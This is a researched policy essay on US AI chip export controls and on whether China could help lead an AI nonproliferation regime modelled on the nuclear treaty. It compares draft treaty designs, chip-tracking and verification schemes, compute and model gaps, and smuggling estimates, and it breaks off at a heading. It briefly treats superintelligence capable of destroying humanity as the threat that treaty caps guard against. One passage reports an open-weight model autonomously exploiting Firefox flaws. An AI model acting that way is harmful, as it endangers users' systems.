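# US chip export controls and whether China could help lead an AI nonproliferation regime

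## What is an AI nonproliferation regime, and why would it need China?

An AI nonproliferation regime would be an arrangement in which the states with the most capable AI restrict its spread to other states and to non-state groups such as terrorists. No such regime exists yet. Researchers have drafted several, mostly modelled on nuclear nonproliferation treaties, and they disagree about where China belongs. The United States and China lead the world in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a regime without China would leave out one of the two leaders. But since October 2022 Washington has used export controls to deny China advanced AI chips, the specialised processors that supply most of the computing power, or compute, behind such models. The controls also cover chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to AI chips,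 and related rules apply to third countries. Beijing calls this containment. Washington would therefore be asking Beijing to help police the spread of AI while trying to hold China back.

### Nonproliferation and arms control

Nonproliferation limits who has a technology, while arms control limits what its holders may build, test or keep. Aaron Scher, a researcher at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrates the difference with nuclear examples in his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* Under arms control agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union cut their stockpiles, stopped certain kinds of tests and gave up certain kinds of missiles. The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) left the nuclear states with their weapons and was meant to keep all other states from getting any.

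In arms control, each rival restrains itself in exchange for the other's restraint. Nonproliferation requires rivals to act together against third parties, some of which may be friends or customers of one of them.

The NPT is a bargain between unequal groups of states. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, Russia (as heir to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. All other members renounce nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The five promise not to hand over nuclear weapons or help anyone else make them. They also promise to negotiate towards disarmament, which gives the treaty a small element of arms control.

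How well the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has worked is debatable, but fewer countries have built the bomb than officials had feared. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, expected eight new nuclear states by 1973, according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non Proliferation*. His list included Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany, none of which has built a bomb. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft AI treaty modelled partly on the NPT, count 191 parties to the nuclear treaty and four failures. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed, and North Korea signed and then left. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the NPT as Cold War enemies, which is a large part of why people now look to China.

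### What a co-guarantor has to do

The Soviet Union was more than a signatory of the NPT. Together with the United States it acted as a guarantor, and a Chinese co-guarantor of an AI regime would have five tasks:

1. Help write the rules, so that other states cannot dismiss them as American ones.
2. Keep the rules itself.
3. Withhold key goods from others. For AI these are chips, chipmaking tools and the trained parameters, or weights, of powerful models.
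4. Help verify that others comply, and let others check its own compliance.
5. Help punish violators, including its own friends.

A government might withhold a technology for its own reasons, or keep a rule because breaking it would be dangerous at home, but verification is harder to get from an unwilling partner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the United States and China might check each other. To locate chips, inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips there and leave cameras behind, or engineers could build chips that report their own location. Inspections could start at once but need physical access, while location reporting needs better protection against tampering than chips now have. Scher and Thiergart conclude that verification is probably feasible, given strong political will and some participation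 from the countries under inspection.

Limits on research would require even more cooperation. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible verification methods, including whistleblower channels, resident auditors in AI companies, automated review of training code and international search warrants. Scher cites an estimate that about half the algorithmic innovations in two well-known models, one American and one Chinese, took fewer than eight high-end chips to develop. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. Inspectors would depend largely on people inside the country being free to talk to them, which a hostile government can easily prevent.

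### Three designs, three places for China

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives China the largest role. It is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The treaty would cap the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. No one could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the proposed limit.

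A second limit, on hardware, makes the first one enforceable. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone could therefore cross the lower threshold on hidden chips, but reaching the upper one would be impractical. Monitors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

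In this design, the United States and China are the founders and first two members of an Executive Council, which takes its active decisions by consensus. Each has a veto over the technical body that runs the system, receives everything that body collects, and may use its own intelligence services to check on the other. Short-notice inspections of suspect sites also need the Council's consensus, so either founder could apparently block one on its own soil. The intelligence work would partly make up for this weakness. Penalties begin with extra monitoring, the surrender of hardware and sanctions, and as a last resort members may sabotage or bomb a data centre. China would have all five of the co-guarantor's tasks. Because the caps bind the founders too, the scheme is as much arms control as nonproliferation.

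Under the draft treaty, members could normally buy AI chips from one another, with each sale tracked. Every transfer of chipmaking tools would need the consensus of the Council, which would have to weigh the risk that the buyer will divert the tools or leave the treaty. Non-members could normally buy neither chips nor tools. If China joined, the American ban on selling it advanced chips would mostly lapse, but Washington would keep a veto over tools for Chinese factories. Beijing would gain the same veto over tools for American factories, and it is hard to imagine Congress accepting that. Scher and colleagues cite today's US controls as a precedent for the embargo on non-members, so export controls would continue, with China among the countries imposing them. They say that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and that the United States would be giving up its technological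 lead.

Haydn Belfield, of the University of Cambridge, argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that the October 2022 rules are already the beginnings of a nonproliferation regime for advanced chips. He proposes turning them into a "Secure Chips Agreement," under which an international agency would set safety and security standards for frontier AI and check whether each state applied them. Only states that passed could import advanced chips in quantity. This follows Article III of the NPT, which allows members to export nuclear material and equipment only under IAEA safeguards.

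Belfield would build the regime in stages. Governments would first give every advanced chip an identity number and log its transfers in a registry, which could start with reports from six companies. They would then add random audits and a chain of custody that makes the last recorded holder answerable for a missing chip. Later chips would carry security features, such as a circuit that replies to a coded signal fast enough to show that the chip is roughly where its owner says it is. Members would withhold chips from states outside the system only in the last stage.

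The plan needs few participants because so few companies can make the goods. Belfield notes that each dual-use item controlled by nuclear exporters has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI chip supply chain have between one and three. These firms are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield expects the agency to start without China because of general hostility between China and the United States, Chinese objections to the controls and Western fear of espionage. China would therefore be a target at first, but it could become a member later, since the agreement offers a way to loosen the restrictions if Beijing gives verifiable assurances. Belfield argues that this would be less antagonistic than a plain denial. That may be true, but China would be joining a system whose rules others had written, and it could no longer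 perform the first of the co-guarantor's tasks.

The third design comes from Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Their "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025) combines deterrence between the great powers, nonproliferation towards everyone else, and American competitiveness. They compare chips to enriched uranium and plutonium because all three are physical goods that a government can count, track and intercept, unlike an algorithm. They say states should know where the high-end chips are, stop smugglers, and guard the weights of the strongest models against theft.

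*Superintelligence Strategy* aims its nonproliferation measures at terrorists, criminals and reckless smaller states. In an interview for the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Defense, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Unleash A New Cold War*, co-author Dan Hendrycks said that this part of the plan "is not about restricting access to other superpowers", and that the United States might even want to coordinate with China on it. He also warned that a China with no chips at all might have more reason to invade Taiwan, where the best ones are made. China is therefore a possible partner in nonproliferation, though not a founding member as it would be under MIRI's draft. It is also the main target of the plan's deterrence part, in which Washington prepares to attack rival AI projects that come close to a monopoly, by cyber means if it can. The paper also recommends strengthening existing export controls,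 partly to stop smuggling into China. There is Cold War precedent for combining threats with quiet cooperation, but it is a lot to ask Beijing to help hunt for smuggled chips when many of them are on their way to Chinese buyers.

### The argument against a Chinese role

The case that the controls rule China out can be set out in a few steps:

1. An effective regime needs China's willing help.
2. The controls treat China as a state to be denied the technology.
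3. A state treated that way will not willingly help.
4. No trade that Washington could offer would repair this.

It follows that there will be no effective regime while the controls stand. Sebastian Mallaby, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, made the core of this argument in the Council's 2026 podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*. He said that if Washington makes China the enemy over chips, "obviously, they’re not going to collaborate with you on a non-proliferation regime". His guest, Chris McGuire, who had worked on the controls at the National Security Council under President Biden, did not contest the second step. He said officials took a rule that had cut off one Chinese company, Huawei, and applied its logic to certain chips for the whole country. The other three steps are open to challenge.

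The first step, that China is needed, depends on how far ahead the United States is. Scher and Thiergart allow that international cooperation may be unnecessary, at least in the short term, if strong export controls and very strong security around model weights preserve the American lead. Washington could then govern frontier AI by domestic law. They add that the controls help verification in one way, by concentrating chips in fewer countries so that fewer governments have to agree. But the lead appears small. In November 2025 Scher and colleagues guessed that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint US–Chinese pause without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. Mallaby put the gap at three to six months in 2026. McGuire expects it to widen as frontier models demand more compute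 than China can muster, and if he is right, the case for needing China will weaken over time. Even then, Belfield's allied suppliers could do nothing about a capable open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, alter and run, once a Chinese company had released it. On present evidence, any regime that tries to limit models as well as chips needs China.

McGuire mainly disputed the third step. He said the controls did not make China unwilling to help, because officials already thought it was unwilling. He said Beijing regards arms control as something the Americans did to the Soviet Union to make it lose the Cold War, and that China's conduct in cyberspace and intelligence gave no sign of good faith. He also considered joint management of AI with China far riskier than a large American lead. McGuire was defending his own policy, and Mallaby, who had just visited Chinese companies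 and academics, reported a livelier debate there about keeping AI under human control. Still, McGuire's point exposes a gap in the argument, which assumes that Chinese help was available before October 2022. If Beijing would have refused anyway, though, dropping the controls would not secure its help, and the regime is unattainable for a different reason.

China now looks less likely to refuse cooperation outright. In October 2026, with the US chip controls still in force, Beijing proposed its own curbs on technology exports, including AI, while the two governments were making progress in talks on AI safety and on a channel for notifying each other of dangerous AI incidents, according to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026). This counts against the strongest form of the third step. But talks and a notification channel are much less than joint enforcement against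 third parties, so it could still be true that a state under embargo will cooperate only where it has an interest of its own.

That leaves the fourth step. Mallaby thinks an earlier offer of joint control might have won China over, and both MIRI's draft and Belfield's agreement trade chips for verified commitments. Peter Salib would instead threaten China's access to chips. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), published on the national security site Lawfare, he argues that Washington must be ready to throttle China to get a pacing deal, an agreement on how fast AI development should go. On this view, lifting the controls early would waste leverage. But Salib also thinks China will refuse any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, whereas McGuire describes the purpose of the controls as keeping the largest possible lead. If Salib is right about Beijing, the US would have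 to give up some of that lead to get a deal, and a few shipments of chips that left the ranking unchanged would not be enough.

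## What do the US controls deny China, and how much do they slow it?

Washington can deny China advanced chips, memory and chipmaking tools because, as Belfield noted, the few companies that make them are nearly all in the United States or in places friendly to it.

### The suppliers

The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, using software from a few Western firms such as Synopsys and Cadence. TSMC in Taiwan makes the chips, printing their circuits with lithography machines, which project patterns onto silicon with light. Only ASML in the Netherlands builds the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines needed for the finest patterns, and the Dutch government has kept them out of China since 2019. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast, McGuire called chipmaking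 tools the foundation of the whole policy. Five companies make most of the advanced tools: ASML, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States. A country that could buy their machines freely could in time make its own chips.

China has companies at most of these steps, but they are years behind. Huawei designs AI chips and SMIC makes them. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, trace much of Huawei's weakness to SMIC, which cannot pack transistors as densely as TSMC without better lithography machines. They doubt China will have its own version of those machines before 2030. Huawei can make its chips bigger instead, but a bigger chip is more likely to contain a defect. That is partly why Huawei recovered more easily in phones, whose processors are small. Huawei can also wire more chips together. Its planned systems join 8,192,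 compared with 72 in one of Nvidia's racks, but data moves more slowly between chips that are far apart. Neither approach helps with memory, and China's main memory maker, CXMT, has not managed to mass-produce HBM.

Many of these goods never pass through the United States, so ordinary export law would not stop TSMC from selling a chip to a buyer in Shenzhen. The US therefore relies on the foreign direct product rule, which treats a foreign-made item as American if it is a direct product of US technology or software, or if it came from a factory whose key machines are products of US technology. This applies even if the chip contains no American parts. The seller needs a US licence if the controls cover the item and its destination or buyer. McGuire said that no one can design US technology out of the advanced chip supply chain, so in practice the rule covers every advanced chip factory in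 the world.

The foreign direct product rule dates from 1959. In May 2020 the first Trump administration applied it to Huawei, which was then selling 5G base stations around the world. Foreign factories using US tools now needed a licence to make chips that Huawei had designed. Huawei could still buy chips designed by other companies, so in August the Commerce Department extended the rule to almost any chip made with US technology if Huawei was a party to the sale. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. In 2022 the Biden administration applied the rule to all of China, but only for chips above a certain performance.

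### Three rules and the gaps they left

The October 2022 rule covered both chips and chipmaking tools. A chip needed a licence if it reached set limits for both calculating speed and the speed of exchanging data with other chips. US rules now express calculating speed as total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 4,992, just above the limit of 4,800. Its links to other chips ran at 600 gigabytes a second, exactly the limit for data exchange. The rule also required licences for tools going to Chinese factories that make advanced chips, and for Americans supporting the work of those factories.

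The controls applied only to chips that exceeded both limits, so Nvidia could comply by getting under one of them. It cut the link speed to 400 gigabytes a second, left the calculating speed alone, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek reported training V3, the Chinese model that did most to make people doubt the controls, on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia could sell legally.

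In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the link-speed test, which brought both chips under control. It also added a measure of performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a designer could have split one large processor into several small ones, each below the limit. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 now needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or higher. Companies headquartered in China needed a licence wherever they took delivery, as did buyers in some 40 other countries from which chips might be resold. The rule also restricted more equipment for immersion lithography, the older technique with which SMIC had just made a 7-nanometre phone chip for Huawei.

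Nvidia responded with the H20, which computes slowly enough to stay within the export limits but has very fast memory. Fast memory helps a chip answer users' questions because it spends much of that time fetching data. Huawei could also still buy high-bandwidth memory (HBM) abroad for its own chips. The December 2024 rule restricted exports of HBM and 24 more types of chipmaking tool, and blacklisted 140 more companies and organisations. It also extended the foreign direct product rule to tools made abroad. Japan and the Netherlands were exempt because they had their own controls, developed through what the American Action Forum, a US think tank, describes as joint work with Washington since 2022.

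Some gaps came from poor enforcement. Despite the 2020 rule, TSMC made about two million processor dies that ended up in Huawei's AI chips. Other gaps were policy choices. McGuire pointed out in the spring of 2026 that DeepSeek could lawfully train its next model entirely on rented American computers, and Washington didn't address this until November, when it issued a rule on remote access. The second Trump administration also chose not to enforce Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, and it approved sales of the H20 and later the stronger H200.

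### What the controls are for

In October 2022 the Commerce Department gave mainly military reasons for the controls. It said China was using advanced chips to build weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had described a broader aim. He said Washington used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in chips but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". In April 2023 he denied that the controls were a technology blockade and called them narrow measures to protect national security.

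McGuire's account is closer to the first of Sullivan's speeches. The first rule came out a month before ChatGPT. McGuire said some officials were certain that AI would keep improving as developers used more compute, while he thought it a strong possibility. Either way, the policy looked worthwhile. Officials expected powerful AI to matter in cyberattacks, on the battlefield and in the economy. McGuire said the largest possible lead should be the lasting aim of US policy. American Compass, a conservative think tank, likewise describes the objective as the largest possible lead in total AI computing power.

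The difference between these reasons matters for a future regime. If the controls are meant to keep AI out of certain weapons, China could in principle satisfy Washington, for example by accepting inspections. But if they are meant to give the US the largest possible lead, nothing China could promise would make them unnecessary.

### How much compute China has

The controls have coincided with a large gap in compute between the United States and China. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Dan Wang, in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, gives the same ratio, roughly seven to one.

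Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese developers, especially start-ups, are short of money as well as chips. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Some of the gap with US developers would therefore exist without the controls, though the controls probably also discourage investment, since companies have little reason to raise money for chips they can't buy.

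China produces a much smaller share of AI computing power than it holds. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* (May 2026), wrote that China would produce about 2% as much AI computing power as US firms that year. Somala and Bye, who compare Huawei with Nvidia alone, estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 to Nvidia's 6 million, and that Huawei's best chip has about one-seventh the performance of Nvidia's B300. Multiplying the two ratios puts Huawei's output at a little under 4% of Nvidia's. McGuire had given a figure of 4% on the podcast and called it generous.

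Most of the difference between 2% and 4% comes from using different denominators, since Google and other American companies also design AI chips. Estimates of Huawei's output also differ. In testimony published by the Hudson Institute in June 2026, David Feith cited the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which expects Huawei to make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s. Somala and Bye's figures imply about 214,000. Even that is a small fraction of the American total, which the Institute for Progress puts at 6.89 million.

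Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2030, in both chip performance and total output. If Huawei loses access to foreign memory chips, its output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

Satellite pictures offer a partial check on these numbers. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye counted and measured the cooling units on the roofs to work out how much power the computers could draw, and used estimates of Huawei's sales to infer which chips were there. They estimated that the site has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the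 world, has about 14 times as much.

Smuggling makes up for part of the shortfall. Indictments and investigative reports point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The true figure is probably higher, since much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the AI compute in China, and eight times what Cottier and Bye found at Horinger.

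Two other pieces of evidence suggest that the trade is large. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips, although trade statistics can disagree for innocent reasons. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the data centre's other power use, so this would be about a million H100s, or a smaller number of newer, more powerful chips.

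Chinese developers say they are short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company had never lacked money and that the problem was the ban on advanced chips. McGuire said that Alibaba and others say the same. Companies that want the controls lifted have a reason to say this, but lobbying is a weaker explanation when a company turns away customers. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, paused new subscriptions while it added capacity because its servers were near their limit, according to Creative Strategies' *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*.

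### How far behind Chinese models are

The gap in models is much smaller than the gap in compute, though estimates vary. McGuire put China eight months behind in May 2026. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model at cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. In December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind.

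These figures measure different things. McGuire compared countries, and he did not explain how he reached his number. Barry and Raschka compared open-weight models with closed ones. The comparisons overlap because the best open-weight models are Chinese. But Raschka warns that American companies may have private models stronger than anything they sell, in which case a comparison of released models would understate the American lead.

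The measured lag also depends on the skill tested. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning that uses photos of IKEA furniture assembly, but an average of four months on a general index for early 2026. The lag also depends on the day it is measured. Raschka looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached Kimi's score on a general index. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the model on 4 November. It had grown to 93 days by 3 December only because 29 days had passed, and it will keep growing until a better open-weight model appears.

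The choice of test questions is probably the largest source of disagreement. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests, whose questions any developer can see, and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers may have tuned their models to the public questions, intentionally or not. But the private figure may be somewhat too high, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and bugs at those companies can make a model look worse than it is. If public tests understate the gap by almost half, Raschka's three months becomes five or six, which is close to Barry's result and not far from McGuire's. A gap of about six months seems a reasonable working figure for late 2026.

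### Why the two gaps are so different

One explanation for how China can be seven times behind in compute but only half a year behind in models is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In Mallaby's example, an American company might pay physicists to write problems and work through the solutions. A follower can then put similar problems to the finished model and train on its answers, at a fraction of the cost. The follower can learn more this way as American models improve, and chip controls do nothing to prevent it, since the answers travel over the internet.

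McGuire said that distillation speeds up some parts of training but cannot replace all of it, and it does not supply the chips needed to serve customers. American companies are trying to shut distillation down. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese developers, has called on policymakers to disrupt it and to tighten the chip controls. By November 2026, both Washington and the American labs were acting against the methods that Chinese developers had relied on, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*.

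The controls have not kept China away from the frontier, and some observers conclude from the small gap between Chinese and American models that they have failed. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in 2026, ranked third on one broad index, and the newsletter Interconnects wrote that Moonshot was competing with Anthropic and OpenAI with "far, far fewer resources". But the controls may still have had an effect, since no one knows what Moonshot would have built with as many chips as it wanted. Chinese developers have also had a great deal of American hardware, some of it legal, some rented and some smuggled, so their success is at least partly evidence that the controls were leaky.

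McGuire, by contrast, expects the controls to constrain China more as models need more compute, partly because Huawei's chips are falling further behind Nvidia's. Huawei's best chip was about five times worse than Nvidia's in early 2026 and, under Huawei's own plans, would be 17 times worse within two years. He said China might not have enough compute by 2027 or 2028 to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. He thinks much tighter controls could lengthen the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24.

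If McGuire is right, the gap in models should be widening, but there is little sign of this so far. Epoch AI's average for open-weight models rose only slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four months in the first part of 2026. In cybersecurity, the gap has narrowed. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a gap of four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In Raschka's data, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64.

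The difference in ability can still grow while the lag in months stays the same. The four-month lag that Epoch AI reported amounted to roughly the difference in ability between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If AI progress is speeding up, a four-month lag will mean a larger difference next year. The claim that the controls will constrain China more is a forecast about 2027 and 2028, and smuggling, rented chips and distillation have so far eased the chip shortage. Because Washington and the American labs are restricting these routes, the next two years should be a better test of the controls than the last four.

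For now, the controls seem to have limited how much AI China can run more than how good its best models are. That helps limit Chinese power, because a country with fewer chips can run fewer AI agents for its armed forces and companies. It helps much less with nonproliferation, because a single release can be enough to spread a dangerous model. Washington blacklisted Z.ai in January 2025, but the company later released GLM-5.3 for anyone to download. In tests that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the model used security fixes that had not yet reached users to break into six recent versions of the Firefox browser, without human help and for about $1,000 each.

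## Did US rules for third countries cast China as the proliferator?

Washington has tried once to control the worldwide spread of powerful AI models as well as chips. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the branch of the Commerce Department that runs the controls, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Some of its stated reasons would suit a nonproliferation treaty. The *Framework* cites government assessments that AI could help people without expert training make chemical or biological weapons, and that non-state groups as well as states might benefit. But the rule also put China, along with Iran and Russia, in the group of countries barred from buying.

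### Three tiers and a quota

The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Canada, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, were in the top tier and could buy chips without limit. Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, were in the bottom tier. BIS would normally refuse them advanced chips, however small the order, and would also refuse any company headquartered there, even if the chips were going to a third country. All other countries were in the middle tier. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) counted about 150 of them, and Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) described the tier as ranging from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia.

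BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) gave each middle-tier country a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. That equals about 50,000 Nvidia H100s, since each performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second and so has a TPP of about 15,800 (989 × 16). The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also gives a total of 50,000 chips. It puts the largest allowance for a single company at 320,000 chips, which matches the regulation's figure of 5.064 billion TPP at 15,825 per chip. BIS would normally approve licences until a country reached its quota and refuse them afterwards. A government that signed an agreement with Washington could double its quota.

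Fifty thousand H100s would meet most countries' commercial needs, but a frontier developer needs many more. Colossus 2 in Tennessee has more than 20 times as much computing power. Still, the quota would not have stopped a country from training a capable model, since DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips that calculate as fast as H100s. The exemption for small orders also let a buyer in the middle tier import 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, and these did not count towards the quota. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) warned that a company could collect far more by ordering through several shell companies, and suggested cutting the exemption to about 300 chips. The rule was mainly about where the largest clusters would be, because officials expected the main breakthroughs to come from scale.

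A company could go beyond the quota by becoming a "validated end user", in effect a trusted operator of data centres. Under the terms in BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), an American or allied operator had to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in top-tier countries and could put no more than 7% in any single country outside that tier. American operators also had to keep at least half in the United States. An operator from a middle-tier country could install up to 320,000 H100s in one country by 2027, and these did not count towards that country's quota.

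In return, operators would have had to report to BIS twice a year how many chips of each type they had in each building, and let officials review their records on site. Operators from the middle tier would also have had to name their customers and explain how they could show that the chips were still in the country, for example by timing signals to nearby servers. BIS also forbade windows in the server halls. Much of this resembles Belfield's plan for a chip registry with audits and location checks, except that the inspectors would have worked for one government.

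The rule also required companies to get a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, about 30 times the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3. BIS would normally refuse if the recipient came from outside the top tier. Using the foreign direct product rule, BIS claimed authority over such models even when a developer trained them abroad, as long as the chips were products of US technology. Open-weight models were exempt. So was any closed model less capable than the best open one, since there is little point in restricting capabilities that people can already download. The best open models are now Chinese, so each strong release from DeepSeek or Moonshot could have exempted some American closed models.

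### The rule beside the nuclear treaty

The AI Diffusion Rule had some of the machinery of the NPT, but very different politics.

| | NPT | AI Diffusion Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it | The United States and the Soviet Union led the drafting, and other states negotiated changes | BIS, after talks with companies and foreign partners |
| Who consented | Every member state, by joining | No foreign government, though some could have signed side agreements |
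| What restrained states received | Access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks | Chips up to a quota, and more for governments that aligned with US policy |
| Limits on the holders | No transfer of nuclear weapons, and a duty to negotiate towards disarmament | Limits on where companies could send chips and weights, but none on what they could build at home |
| Who checked | The IAEA | BIS |
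| China's place | Recognised nuclear-weapon state | Embargoed destination |

The most obvious difference between the nuclear treaty and the US chip rules is consent. Sweden could have built a bomb but chose to join a treaty that gave other states obligations to it, whereas the US set Switzerland's chip quota without its agreement. The White House said that officials had spent ten months talking to companies, members of Congress and foreign partners, but consultation gave those partners much less say than a vote would have.

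Like the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the US rule would have restrained those who already had the technology. The treaty bars nuclear powers from handing over their weapons, and the rule would have barred American companies from sending the weights of their best closed models to most of the world. But the rule had no counterpart to the treaty's duty to negotiate towards disarmament, and one of its declared aims was to keep frontier training in the United States and allied countries.

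The NPT gave China the status of a nuclear-weapon state long before Beijing was willing to join, so China could join as one when it changed its mind. The AI Diffusion Rule, by contrast, set no conditions that China could meet to leave the bottom tier. The same regulation lists China and India as the two eligible destinations under an older programme for trusted buyers of other goods, but BIS excluded China from the version for data centres.

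### Nonproliferation or trade policy?

The AI Diffusion Rule can reasonably be called a nonproliferation measure. BIS set quotas even for friendly countries such as Israel, Poland and Portugal, because chips can be resold and model weights stolen there too, and because the United States might not trust every friendly government with very powerful AI. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, described officials as weighing commercial pressure to export against their wish to control the proliferation of the technology. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, compared the rule to the handling of nuclear technology during the Cold War. As with civilian nuclear power, ordinary users would still have had access. The White House said that the overwhelming majority of chip orders were small enough to be exempt from both licences and quotas.

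Other parts of the rule are hard to explain as nonproliferation. The White House said it was essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails", which is a goal about market share. A trusted operator had to remove advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment from its supply chain. Some of that equipment may be a security risk, but a Huawei processor in Brazil doesn't help a terrorist steal an American model. A government could get more chips mainly by aligning its export controls with Washington's. MERICS concluded that middle-tier countries would have to choose between accepting the limits and joining the campaign against China's technological ambitions. The NPT, by contrast, gives its non-nuclear members access to peaceful nuclear technology in return for renouncing nuclear weapons themselves.

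The tiers only partly matched countries' positions on China. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) described the 18 allies as states that had explicitly aligned themselves with Washington on China, but Lithuania, which has quarrelled with Beijing more openly than most of Europe, was in the middle tier, while Spain was in the top one. The conditions on operators show more clearly that BIS was worried about China and other embargoed countries. Operators had to disclose almost every investor from those countries, cut ties with their armed forces, and deny unescorted access to anyone who had worked for their governments. The reasons given for the rule also include non-state groups, but most of its detailed conditions concern embargoed states, of which China is by far the most important in AI.

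The rule therefore looks more like an embargo on China, with a nonproliferation system built around it to stop leaks. COCOM, the committee through which Western governments coordinated embargoes on communist states from 1949 to 1994, may be a closer Cold War parallel than the NPT, although COCOM's members made decisions together. In this system, China was the proliferator in the sense that Iran is one in nuclear policy, a state trying to acquire what others must not sell it. It might obtain chips through many of the countries in the middle tier. Beijing could not have acted as co-guarantor of such a system, because one of the system's main purposes was to keep chips from China.

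### Reactions and repeal

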